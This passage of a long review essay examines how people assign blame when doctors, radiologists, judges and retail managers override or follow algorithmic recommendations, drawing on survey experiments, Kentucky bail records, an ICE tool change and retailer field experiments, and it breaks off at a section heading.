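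Among Americans, the penalty for overriding was again the same for both doses and statistically significant for each, but it was only about a third of its earlier size. Tacconelli and colleagues present their result as a replication, which is fair as far as the pattern goes. The penalty may have shrunk because people became less impressed by AI between 2020 and 2023, or because the survey company and the wording of the question changed. In the later survey, even the lowest-rated doctor scored above the middle of the scale.

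German adults penalised overriding when the doctor gave the standard dose, but hardly at all when he gave the nonstandard one. The German physicians showed the opposite pattern, with a significant penalty only for the nonstandard dose. The data don't support a theory based on this contrast, such as that physicians accept a colleague's reason for sticking with standard care but not for a risky departure. The researchers' analysis tests the difference between a sample's two penalties as the effect of the recommendation, and that effect was not significant among the physicians (*p* = 0.26) or the German public (*p* = 0.09). With only about 60 physicians per version, uneven results are to be expected.

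Averaged over the two doses, overriding lowered ratings by about 0.5 points among German physicians, 0.4 among Americans and 0.2 among German adults. The physicians worked at university hospitals and may have been more comfortable with medical AI than court-appointed experts are.

Even when the treatment is the same, however, the AI's recommendation can give respondents different evidence about the doctor's skill. Suppose the standard dose harms the patient. If the AI had recommended that dose, nothing in the story suggests that anyone knew better. If it had recommended the other one, a respondent may conclude that the AI had detected something about the patient that the doctor missed. The harm doesn't prove that the other dose would have been safer, but it is some evidence for it. Some of the harsher judgment of doctors who override could therefore be a sensible inference about their skill,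 and we can't tell from these experiments how much.

### Missing what the AI found

Radiologists offer a simpler case, because the doctor's action can stay exactly the same while the AI's finding changes. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues used this in a pair of experiments with 1,334 people, which AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* (2025) describes in detail. One story concerned a missed brain bleed and the other a missed lung cancer, and in both the radiologist was being sued. The researchers varied what participants read about an AI that had examined the same images. These are the percentages who sided against the radiologist:

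| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found it, and 50% of the scans it flags are normal | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist contradicted a correct AI, the share of participants who found the radiologist at fault was about 17 percentage points higher in the brain case and 14 points higher in the cancer case than when there was no AI. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong did not clearly protect the radiologist. Most of the difference between overriding and following therefore came from extra blame for the override. This matches Anderson's findings on auditors and is the opposite of what Pezzo and Pezzo found.

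#### Disclosing the error rate

People were more forgiving once they knew how often the AI was wrong. In the brain case, learning that half of the AI's flags were false alarms reduced the share finding fault from 72.9% to 48.8%, no higher than without AI. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein says this is because people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Learning the false-alarm rate reminds them that a flag can be wrong.

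The other figure was that only 1% of the scans the AI clears are abnormal. An AI with that record rarely misses anything, so a bleed it did miss was probably hard to see. That makes the radiologist's mistake more excusable, and the share of participants who found fault fell from 50% to 34%.

In the cancer case, the error rates changed opinion by only 6 or 7 points. With about 136 people in each group, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Bernstein's team suggests that people may view the two illnesses and their consequences differently. Disclosure is a promising way to reduce blame for overrides, but it has worked convincingly in only one scenario.

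It may also make people too forgiving. Lawyers for the radiologist would stress that a false-alarm rate of 50% shows the AI is fallible. But that rate also means that a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed before the radiologist looks at it, which is a very good reason to look carefully when the patient is about to receive a blood-thinning drug. The researchers tried only one value for each error rate. If 5% of flags were false alarms instead of 50%, disclosure might well increase the blame.

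#### Reading the scan twice

Radiologists may be able to reduce their exposure to malpractice claims by changing when they consult the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2026) gave 282 people a story about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient was given a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it first without the AI and then with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

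About 75% of people who were told of a single reading (106 of 142) found that the radiologist had failed in his duty of care, compared with 53% of those told of two readings (74 of 140). These figures are close to the earlier results for the brain case, in which 72.9% found fault when the radiologist contradicted the AI and 56.3% did when there was no AI. The second reading seems to have removed almost all of the extra blame for overriding, though this conclusion depends on comparing two separate experiments.

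Nobody knows yet which part of the procedure helped. The radiologist who read twice took more care, and he also formed a view before the AI could influence him. To separate the two, a third group could read about a radiologist who looked twice after seeing the AI's flag. If people blamed him as little as the one who started without the AI, the extra effort would explain the benefit. If they blamed him more, the independent first view would matter too. The study did not examine people's reasons, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, points out that it is unknown whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

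These results suggest that a magistrate's failed override would also look more responsible if the magistrate had recorded a provisional decision before seeing the risk tool's recommendation. But any switch to the tool's answer would then be visible, as with Almog's workers.

### A judge who grants probation

People assigned blame differently when the decision-maker was a judge. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked Americans about a repeat drunk driver whom a judge had released on probation. The driver then caused another drunk-driving accident, which killed a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge had decided alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation, which the judge accepted, or prison, which the judge rejected.

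The 2,765 people in the first two samples blamed judges who had an algorithm's advice slightly more than judges who decided alone, by 9% of the scale when the judge followed the advice and by 6% when the judge overrode it. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. Legal scholars had expected agreement with an algorithm to shield the judge from blame and disagreement to increase it. An algorithm's advice had about the same effect as a probation officer's. People put some blame on the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less.

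In a third sample of 1,423 people, the algorithm had no significant effect on average, whether the judge agreed or disagreed with it. Ozer and colleagues also found no effect in the first two samples on whether people would vote for the judge. The small increases are therefore uncertain. Together, the three samples are fairly strong evidence that overriding the algorithm did not greatly harm people's opinion of this judge, even though the algorithm had recommended prison and a pedestrian had died because the judge chose otherwise.

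#### Trust in experts and the duty to judge

How much respondents blamed a judge for overriding the algorithm depended on their trust in experts. Ozer and colleagues asked people in the third sample how much they trusted seven kinds of expert. When the judge had overridden the algorithm, those with the most trust blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least. When the judge had decided without an algorithm, trust in experts made no difference. Only a minority, those with the highest trust scores, blamed the overriding judge more than the judge who had no algorithm. The other respondents seem to have found it acceptable to reject the advice.

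Other respondents objected to the judge agreeing with the algorithm. They thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment, and they blamed the judge more. In written comments, some pointed out that it is the judge who holds the office. Ozer and colleagues describe this as a perceived abdication of responsibility, and estimate that it accounts for about two-thirds of the extra blame for agreeing.

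That two-thirds is a share of the effect of agreeing, which was small and not statistically significant in this sample. People also already knew about the death when they said how the judge should have decided, so some of them may have blamed the judge first and found the reason afterwards. Even so, the two groups of critics resemble the two descriptions of an override. People who trust experts blame a judge for going against good advice, while people who see deciding as the judge's job blame a judge for failing to exercise judgment, so a judge who expects both kinds of critic has no safe choice.

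### Why the results differ

#### The profession

People may expect different things of judges and doctors. A judge has a public duty to decide, while a patient mostly wants a correct diagnosis, however the doctor reaches it. The algorithms also differ. A radiology AI reports something already in the image, so a radiologist who contradicts it has missed a visible fact. A sentencing algorithm predicts what a defendant will do, and if the prediction comes true, the defendant is the obvious person to blame.

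This is plausible, but no experiment has put the same override to the same people and changed only the profession. Evidence from other legal cases also doesn't fully fit it, because in one study going along with an AI did reduce a legal decision-maker's perceived responsibility. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 adults about a legal recommendation that had given too little weight to mitigating facts. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at an average of 5.56 when the AI had only searched documents, 4.44 when it had drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could revise or reject, and 3.87 when it had done most of the analysis.

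As the AI did more, the reviewer also had less authority and fewer chances to step in, so it is hard to tell which of these changes people were responding to. The records of how Liu and Li recruited participants and assigned them to the stories are also incomplete. Their results are a reason to doubt that law itself is the exception, but not a strong one.

The stories were also worded differently. In Ozer's version the judge "disagrees" with the algorithm, while Tacconelli's participants assessed a doctor's "rejection" of its recommendation. Disagreeing sounds more thoughtful than rejecting, which sounds more like a refusal. None of these researchers tested whether the wording mattered, though Ozer and colleagues warn that responses to advice may be highly sensitive to framing.

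#### The reliability of the aid

There is better evidence that blame depends on how good people think the aid is, because two teams randomly varied this. Lowe and colleagues found a penalty for overriding a reliable aid and practically none for overriding an unreliable one. In Bernstein's brain case, giving participants the false-alarm rate removed the penalty. Tobia's participants were told that the cancer AI had all the relevant regulatory approvals. Ozer's were told that computer scientists and criminal justice experts had designed the algorithm, but not how accurate it was. If they assumed it was mediocre, their answers look much like those of Lowe's jurors who judged someone for overriding an unreliable aid.

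Clinicians, too, seem readier to excuse someone for relying on an AI's advice when that advice seemed solid. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) describes a survey in which clinicians divided responsibility for a prescription that an AI had issued and a colleague had approved. They held the colleague slightly less responsible when the AI had reported high confidence than when it had reported low confidence. The colleague had followed the AI, however, rather than overridden it.

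Two findings count against this explanation. In Ozer's first two samples, people who trusted algorithms more did not blame the judge more for overriding one. This is not decisive, because trust in algorithms in general may be a poor guide to what someone thinks of a particular court's tool. In *Effects of Decision-Aid Use on Evaluations of Tax Preparer Liability*, Rufus found with 226 jurors that using a decision aid affected a tax preparer's liability regardless of how reliable the aid was. Reliability still looks like the most important known influence, though probably not the only one.

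#### The comparison group

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring overrides against different things. The experiments that included someone with no aid found the following:

| Decision-maker | Blame for overriding, compared with having no aid | Blame for following, compared with having no aid |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor with a highly reliable aid (Lowe) | higher | lower |
| Auditor assessed by trial judges (Anderson) | higher, for incomplete use | about the same |
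| Doctor assessed by students (Pezzo) | about the same | lower |
| Radiologist, no error rates given (Bernstein) | higher | about the same |
| Judge, first two samples (Ozer) | slightly higher | slightly higher |
| Judge, third sample (Ozer) | no clear difference | no clear difference |

In each of the first four rows, overriding looks worse than following, sometimes because overriding adds blame and sometimes because following removes it. Tobia and Tacconelli had no group without an AI, so their results can't show which effect occurred. The difference matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI, because the AI would expose its doctors to a new risk if overriding adds blame, but would offer them new protection if following removes it. For a doctor who already has the AI's recommendation, both effects make it safer to follow, and both would contribute to the deviation penalty in the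 earlier model.

The choice of comparison can't explain the finding about the judge, however, because Ozer's experiment included all three groups and participants still judged the judge who overrode the algorithm no more harshly than the one who followed it.

Following an AI may also protect a doctor less in a real trial than in an experiment. Participants in an experiment can put some of the blame on the AI, but a jury can't assign it any fault because it is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 mock jurors divide fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping scam. About 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI. When the researchers then told them that this wasn't allowed, they shifted some of that blame to the AI's user or the victim in between 27% and 73% of the cases where they had blamed the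 AI, depending on how one counts. None of the scenarios tested a professional's override, but a doctor who follows an AI is its user, so some of the blame that participants in an experiment put on the AI could fall on the doctor at trial.

#### The bad outcome

Nearly all of these stories end in harm, and knowing the outcome changes how people judge the decision. *Juror decision-making in professional liability cases* distinguishes a hindsight effect, which makes people think the bad outcome was more likely than it was, from an outcome effect, which makes them rate the decision-maker lower because the outcome was bad. Both effects have a long history in research on auditors, where outcome effects are robust, according to *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors' evaluations* (Lowe and Reckers, 2006).

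Harm after an override suggests that the algorithm was right, while harm after following it suggests that it was wrong. Hindsight should therefore make an override look especially foolish. This could explain much of the penalty for overriding in the medical cases, but it doesn't explain why the judge wasn't penalized, because the drunk driver's victim also died.

An experiment that involved no luck gives some idea of how people judge when hindsight can't influence them. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had 633 Americans evaluate people who could either keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. An AI or a person had first advised some of these people to be selfish or generous. Each evaluator could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent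 took 3 from the person they were evaluating.

Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing selfish people who had received no advice, 6.12 on those who had ignored advice to be generous, and 4.34 on those who had followed advice to be selfish. It made no difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human. Surprisingly, evaluators also punished generous people slightly more for going against advice, spending an average of 1.92 points on those who had received no advice and about 2.2 on those who had ignored advice to be selfish.

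The advice here was moral rather than predictive, and ignoring a plea for generosity reflects on a person's character in a way that ignoring a risk score doesn't. The extra 0.3 points for generous people is the cleaner measure, and it is tiny.

Because the vignettes begin with harm, they also leave out how often harm occurs, as Tobia and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose jurors find a doctor at fault in 75% of cases where overriding an AI ends in harm, and in 50% of cases where following it does. The AI recommends a treatment that would harm 10% of similar patients, and the doctor knows of an alternative that would harm 8%. If every harmed patient sues, the chance of an adverse verdict is 5% for following the AI and 6% for overriding it. A doctor who thought only about lawsuits would follow the AI, although the alternative would harm two fewer patients in every hundred. If the alternative would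 harm only 6%, the chance of an adverse verdict after an override would fall to 4.5%, and overriding would be legally safer. With these numbers, an override has to reduce the risk of harm by more than a third before it also reduces the doctor's risk of an adverse verdict.

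## What judges do when a recommendation is added to a risk score

Researchers need records of real decisions to find out whether judges act on a fear of blame, ideally from a court where judges began receiving recommendations while everything else stayed the same. Kentucky came close to this in June 2011, and Albright used the change to estimate the effect of a recommendation on its own.

Kentucky judges made bail decisions by phone in a few minutes. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court employee known as a pretrial officer described the defendant and the alleged offence to a judge. Before 8 June 2011, the officer could choose whether to mention if the state's tool rated the defendant low, moderate or high risk. From that date, the officer had to mention the rating, and only low- and moderate-risk cases came with a recommendation against money bail. A judge could override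 the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

The state recommended far more leniency than judges had been showing. About 90% of cases scored below the high-risk cut-off of 14 points, but judges had granted release without money bail in only 32% of cases. To match existing practice, the state would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4.

### Isolating the recommendation

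Albright's first method, differences-in-differences, uses high-risk cases to estimate what would have happened without the recommendation. For example, if lenient decisions had risen by 18 percentage points in low- and moderate-risk cases and by 3 points in high-risk cases, the estimated effect of the policy change would be 15 points.

The rate of lenient decisions rose by an estimated 15 percentage points or so from 31%, an increase of roughly half. (The regression table in the paper's appendix gives 16 to 17 points.) Leniency increased at every score from 0 to 13. It rose by 14.8 points from 60% for defendants with a score of 0, and by 10.1 points from 18% for those with a score of 13.

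This method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the law. They did before it took effect, but Albright could check less than three months of data because Kentucky had changed its scoring on 18 March. That is enough to rule out a sudden divergence but not a slow one. The law, which was about 150 pages long, also made many other changes. It required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, so Albright removed those offences, leaving about 131,000 cases.

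The second method, differences-in-discontinuities, compares defendants just below a cut-off with those just above it, before and after the law. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are nearly equally risky, but after June 2011 only those with 13 had a recommendation for leniency. Defendants with 13 points also had a milder label, "moderate" instead of "high", and were less likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so subtracting the earlier gap in leniency should remove their influence.

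| Cut-off | Gap in lenient decisions before the law | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high risk (13 or 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low or moderate risk (5 or 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Some of the 6.2 points in the top row could come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time rather than from the recommendation, because officers didn't have to mention the risk level until the law took effect.

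#### How often judges already used the risk level

Albright used the bottom row to estimate how often this happened. Defendants who scored 5 always had the same recommendation as those who scored 6, so the gap between the two groups reflects the label. The gap was 9.9 points when every judge heard the label and 7.9 points before that. If judges who heard it reacted the same way in both periods, judges must have used it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9).

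Now let *R* be the effect of the recommendation at the higher cut-off, *L* the effect of the label there, and *F* the effect of the difference in felony convictions. After the law, *R* + *L* + *F* = 12.7. Before it, 0.8 × *L* + *F* = 6.5. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

*R* = 6.2 − 0.2 × *L*.

*L* is at most about 8.1, its value if felony convictions made no difference. The recommendation therefore raised the rate of lenient decisions in marginal cases by between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Judges made lenient decisions in 16% of cases with a score of 14, so this is a relative increase of about 30–40%.

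That range depends heavily on the 80%, which is uncertain because the 2.0-point change it is based on was not statistically significant and the earlier period provides little data. If judges had used risk levels in only 60% of cases before the law, the same calculation would put the bottom of the range at about 1.9 points, and at 50% it would be about zero.

#### Defendants who were obviously low risk

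Another of Albright's checks avoids this problem. It uses the 7% of cases in which people arrested for a misdemeanour had none of the tool's risk factors. A judge could see that they were low risk without the label, so the label should have added almost no information. The share of lenient decisions in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

This is the study's best evidence that recommendations do more than inform judges about risk. It doesn't depend on how many judges had heard the label before, but it still assumes that nothing else in June 2011 made judges more lenient towards these defendants than towards high-risk ones.

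### Reduced blame or obedience to the law

Albright's explanation is that the state takes some of the blame when a release it recommended goes wrong. The formal model gives a needless detention a weight of 1 and a bad release a weight of 3. If a judge expects the state to take a third of the blame, the weight of a bad release falls to 2, and the cut-off for release rises from a 25% risk to 33%.

The results fit this explanation, but Albright had no data on what judges felt. The results also don't show that judges were afraid to override. In Kentucky, overriding meant requiring money bail, the cautious choice for a judge worried about a newspaper story, so fear of blame would have led to more overrides. The recommendation may have reduced that fear.

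A general change in judges' attitudes to jail is a less likely explanation, because they treated high-risk defendants almost exactly as before. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that judges may have been obeying the law, since the statute worded what Albright calls a recommendation as an order. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a court "shall order" the release of a low-risk defendant on a promise to return or on an unsecured bond, which requires no money up front. The same applied to moderate-risk defendants, although the court had to consider extra conditions such as GPS monitoring.

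In *Pretrial Release and HB463*, public defender Damon Preston (2011) took the new law's wording literally. He told colleagues that courts that kept their old detention practices would be violating the law or bending it, unless they were already very lenient. He urged defence lawyers to appeal early and often. Judges might have become more lenient to avoid being reversed, or because they are supposed to follow statutes.

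#### Whether judges had to write down their reasons

For most defendants, the 2011 law did not require judges to justify an override in writing at the initial bail decision. Such a requirement, like the one in the antibiotic alert, would have been another possible explanation. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes, defendants who stayed in jail earned a credit of $100 a day towards their bail, so someone with a $1,000 bail would normally have to be freed after ten days. A judge who refused to release them at that point, because of flight risk or danger, did have to explain why in a written order. *House Bill 463*, the Kentucky General Assembly's official record of the bill, shows that legislators added this duty in an amendment about bail and jail credit.

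Certain drug charges, for which probation could be the default sentence, were an exception. In these cases, a separate section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes also required release without money bail unless the court found a flight risk or a danger. A court that refused release on either ground had to document its reasons, and Preston's summary confirms that this meant a written order. These cases may have contributed to the overall rise in leniency. For other defendants, the judge said only a few words on the phone, which was too little work to explain a rise of 15 points.

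The main section of the 2011 law also let judges override the tool without openly defying the legislature. It required release if the defendant posed a low or moderate risk, but it didn't mention the tool's rating. (A later version of the Kentucky Revised Statutes directs courts to consider the assessment.) A judge who said "flight risk" was therefore making a finding the law called for, which was legally much closer to exercising judgment than to going against the data.

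#### Telling the explanations apart

The American Constitution Society (2018), a progressive legal organisation, reported that the median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overriding the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Obedience to the law could still explain the increase, because some judges may have complied while others relied on the exception for flight risk.

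The increase among obviously low-risk defendants is arguably easier to explain by obedience, since a judge has little to fear from releasing someone with no record on a minor charge. But the allegation itself might have worried the judge. Albright also cites reports that New York judges told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Those judges may have been deflecting blame or accurately describing their reasons.

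Comparing judges in different positions would help show why the recommendation affected their decisions. The effect should have been larger among judges who would soon face voters if the recommendation worked by reducing blame, and larger where defence lawyers often appealed if it worked through obedience.

### Immigration officers and the missing release recommendation

Hausman studied the opposite change at ICE, which removed the release recommendation from its tool on 5 June 2017. The agency also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and with both changes the tool began to recommend detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Hausman compared decisions shortly before and after that date, found that releases fell by half, and attributed the drop to the new version.

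The comparison is good evidence that the software change as a whole mattered, because the people arrested are unlikely to have changed so much overnight. As Hausman acknowledges, it can't show what the recommendation did by itself, since ICE also changed the tool's flight-risk scores. Suppose the old version rated someone a low flight risk and recommended release, and the new one rated them a medium risk and recommended detention. An officer who detained that person could have been responding to either change. To separate the two effects, researchers would need people who received the same score from both versions but different recommendations.

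Unlike judges, ICE officers also work under supervisors who can reverse them. An officer might have read the new version as an instruction from management to detain more people, and Hausman argues that it was one.

Before the change, the officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release someone but almost none of its recommendations to detain. If contradicting an algorithm were uncomfortable in itself, they should have hesitated in both cases. The table compares them with judges in three other places, including Virginia, for which Hausman uses sentencing figures from research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac.

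| Decision-makers | Overrode the more lenient recommendation | Overrode the harsher recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| ICE officers, before June 2017 | well over half | almost never |
| Median Kentucky bail judge | about two-thirds | no such recommendation |
| Virginia judges deciding between prison and an alternative | 57% | 27% |
| Bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |

Many of these overrides moved decisions back towards local practice. ICE detained nearly everyone, Kentucky judges usually required money bail, and 83% of defendants in the mid-Atlantic city went free before trial. Override rates also depend on where officials set the cut-offs. If Kentucky had recommended leniency only for scores below 4, its judges would probably have overridden far fewer recommendations, even if they were no more deferential.

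### Which judges override well

The figures for the mid-Atlantic city come from Angelova and colleagues, who analysed 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrest, which was about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 18% of all its recommendations.

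Judges paid attention to the recommendation. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention. But the displayed score also rose from 5 to 6 at that threshold, so the drop combines the effects of the score and the recommendation.

#### Measuring accuracy without punishing leniency

A lenient judge will see more released defendants miss court or commit a new crime than a strict one will, even if both predict risk equally well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 miss court or commit a new crime. Following the algorithm would mean releasing the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If only 11 of those would have done so, the judge predicted risk less accurately than the algorithm, and leniency doesn't explain the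 difference.

This has the selective labels problem, because the judge may have detained some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would have released. In this city, defendants got whichever judge was working that shift, which was almost random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar people. Some judges released nearly everyone with low scores. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released all of them.

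On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Of the judges, 90% did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides with a coin toss. The researchers got similar results when they estimated the missing outcomes in other ways and when they counted only missed court dates or only new crimes. The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so poor results are harder to excuse as a different view of justice.

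But these judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. They had little chance to learn facts like the one the Harris County magistrate heard from the defendant who had missed court while in custody. The study provides strong evidence that the judges misused the information in the reports, but much less evidence about what a judge could learn by asking questions.

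Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an analysis of the PSA's first field trial, which found that the tool's recommendations had a higher false positive rate than judges deciding alone, apparently because it recommended cash bail too often. Overrides in that court may therefore have corrected mistakes more often.

#### What the better judges did differently

Ten per cent of 62 judges is only about six people, and the individual estimates were too imprecise to identify them reliably, so the following comparisons are only suggestive. The better judges were much less likely than the rest to have worked in law enforcement, but had similar politics, demographics and years of experience. They also overrode the algorithm for defendants who looked similar on paper, and did so about as often, so a court could not identify the better judges from override rates alone.

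The difference seems to lie in how judges use information the algorithm doesn't have. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm used, so it captured the judges' usual habits but not what they added from other sources. The better judges outperformed their model, so what they added helped, but the other judges did worse than theirs and would have made better decisions by sticking to their usual habits.

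The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct, and too little to aggravating factors noted in the report. They set money bail more often, while the better judges more often required treatment or counselling. In a survey, the weaker judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, and the better judges on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

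An unrelated case could also affect the weaker judges. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, reports that these judges released other defendants less often after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Their release rate fell by as much as 12 percentage points over the next few work periods, while the better judges' rate didn't fall.

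Angelova and colleagues treat this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright suggests it could also be fear of blame, because public scrutiny of lenient judges may increase after such a crime. In either case, the weaker judges became more likely to detain people who looked low risk and whom the algorithm recommended releasing. If they were afraid, the fear made them override the algorithm more. Fear of releasing someone and fear of overriding the algorithm push judges toward the same decision only when the algorithm recommends detention.

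### Judges before an election

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges seeking re-election in competitive partisan elections. Shortly before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

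Of the court studies discussed here, this one comes closest to testing whether attribution matters. A judge's name is on the ballot, so a voter who hears about a failed release can vote against the judge. The judges quickly returned to normal, which makes it hard to argue that they had simply learned to trust the algorithm. Misconduct did not improve, and that counts against the idea that public attention made them better at using it.

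The result could reflect a penalty for failed overrides, or simply a wish to look tough on crime. A judge who wanted to detain more people before an election would probably start with high-risk defendants, whether or not an algorithm recommended it. Comparing defendants on either side of the cut-off for detention would help separate these motives. Detentions should rise on both sides if judges wanted to look tough, but only where the algorithm recommends detention if they were afraid of overriding it.

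In survey experiments by Ozer and colleagues, the public blamed a judge only slightly more for overriding an algorithm. Judges may still fear that blame, because they have to worry about an opponent's advertisement as well as the average voter's opinion. Albright gives the example of Milwaukee's district attorney, who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Critics complained partly that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

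### Why the overall effects are modest

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They find that judges often override the tools and show no sign of using them as a substitute for thinking. In the PSA trial of 1,891 cases, error rates did not differ significantly between decisions made with and without the tool. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found less incarceration where courts used risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The odds ratio was 0.63, equivalent to a drop in the incarceration rate from 20% to about 14%.

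Albright's increase of roughly 50% is compatible with this because it concerns whether judges required money bail, not whether defendants got out of jail. Many defendants manage to pay bail, so dropping the requirement saves them money without changing the release rate. According to the American Constitution Society, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial in Kentucky rose by only four points, from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the recommendation, it would have risen by 37 points.

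The effect on judges also faded. Stevenson, who studied the Kentucky law before Albright did, told The Intercept (2020) that judges were "going back to their prior ways". Release without money bail rose by 13 points at first, but more than half of that gain was gone by the start of 2016. Kentucky replaced its tool with the PSA in July 2013, after the period Albright studied, so judges weren't using the same tool throughout. But Stevenson and Doleac also found that a tool's influence on judges declined over time in Virginia.

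The decline doesn't show whether Kentucky judges had been responding to reduced blame or to the law. They may have learned that people still blamed them when they followed a recommendation and the release went wrong, or that higher courts rarely enforced the words "shall order".

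## What managers' overrides in companies show

Mistaken overrides are easier to identify in companies than in courts. Companies can count what they sell, and some have run experiments in which they ignored a share of their managers' overrides and compared the profits.

### Taking away the power to override

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of car spare parts. A data-driven tool flagged parts for removal from particular stores, and merchants could overrule it. For each of about 4,400 parts, the retailer followed the tool in a randomly chosen group of roughly 15% of the flagged stores and let merchants decide in the rest. The researchers subtracted the cost of holding stock from profit, because unsold parts tie up money.

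The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased profit on parts whose sales were still growing but reduced it on mature and declining parts. The gain on each growing part was roughly three times the loss on each of the others, so growing parts must have been a small minority for the overall result to be a loss.

The evidence for the difference between stages is stronger than the evidence for the average loss. The difference was highly significant in all of the researchers' checks, while the average loss was often significant only at the 10% level. The difference also makes sense, because a new part has little sales history, but a merchant might know that a popular car is reaching the age at which its alternators fail. For a part with ten years of sales, the tool's data probably already reflect most of what the merchant remembers.

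*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two larger experiments run by the online fashion retailer Zalando. An algorithm sets Zalando's discounts, and category managers can override it, but only to lower a price. They must also set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can vary it by country. Zalando estimated how good each override would be from the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's.

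In the first experiment, with 32,000 products, Zalando blocked only overrides that it expected to do relatively badly, and profits rose. In the second, with about 650,000 products, it blocked overrides regardless of how well it expected them to do. Revenue fell and profit did not change significantly. Overrides that Zalando expected to do well raised profit, so the second experiment blocked good decisions as well as bad ones.

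The merchants' 5.77% loss is therefore not a general estimate of what managers' judgment costs. Both companies had good and bad overrides and could partly tell them apart in advance, by the age of the product or by predicted margin. A retailer could let merchants overrule the tool on growing parts and make its advice binding on the rest. This would be harder in a court, where the useful facts are often specific to one defendant.

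### Judging an override by the model's later estimate

Without an experiment, researchers need another way to decide whether an override was justified. Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole faced this problem at an American car-parts retailer, as they explain in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. The company supplies nearly half a million different parts, but a typical store has room for about 25,000. A model recommends which parts to stock, and a handful of managers can override it.

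In the product category they studied, managers overrode 48% of recommendations. The researchers classed 53% of all decisions as right, 10% as missed chances to improve on the model, and 38% as overrides that the managers probably shouldn't have made. Subtraction gives the remaining figures, which add up to 101% because of rounding:

| | An override was justified | An override was probably unwarranted |
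|---|---|---|
| Manager overrode the model | about 10% | 38% |
| Manager followed the model | 10% | about 43% |

Around four in five overrides were probably unwarranted. Managers overrode about 50% of the recommendations that deserved it and about 47% of those that didn't, which is little better than choosing at random.

Choi and colleagues are more positive. They found that managers overrode more often, and did better, when a part was new or its demand was volatile. But they overrode only slightly more often. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, which would raise a rate of 48% to about 50%.

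#### What counted as justified

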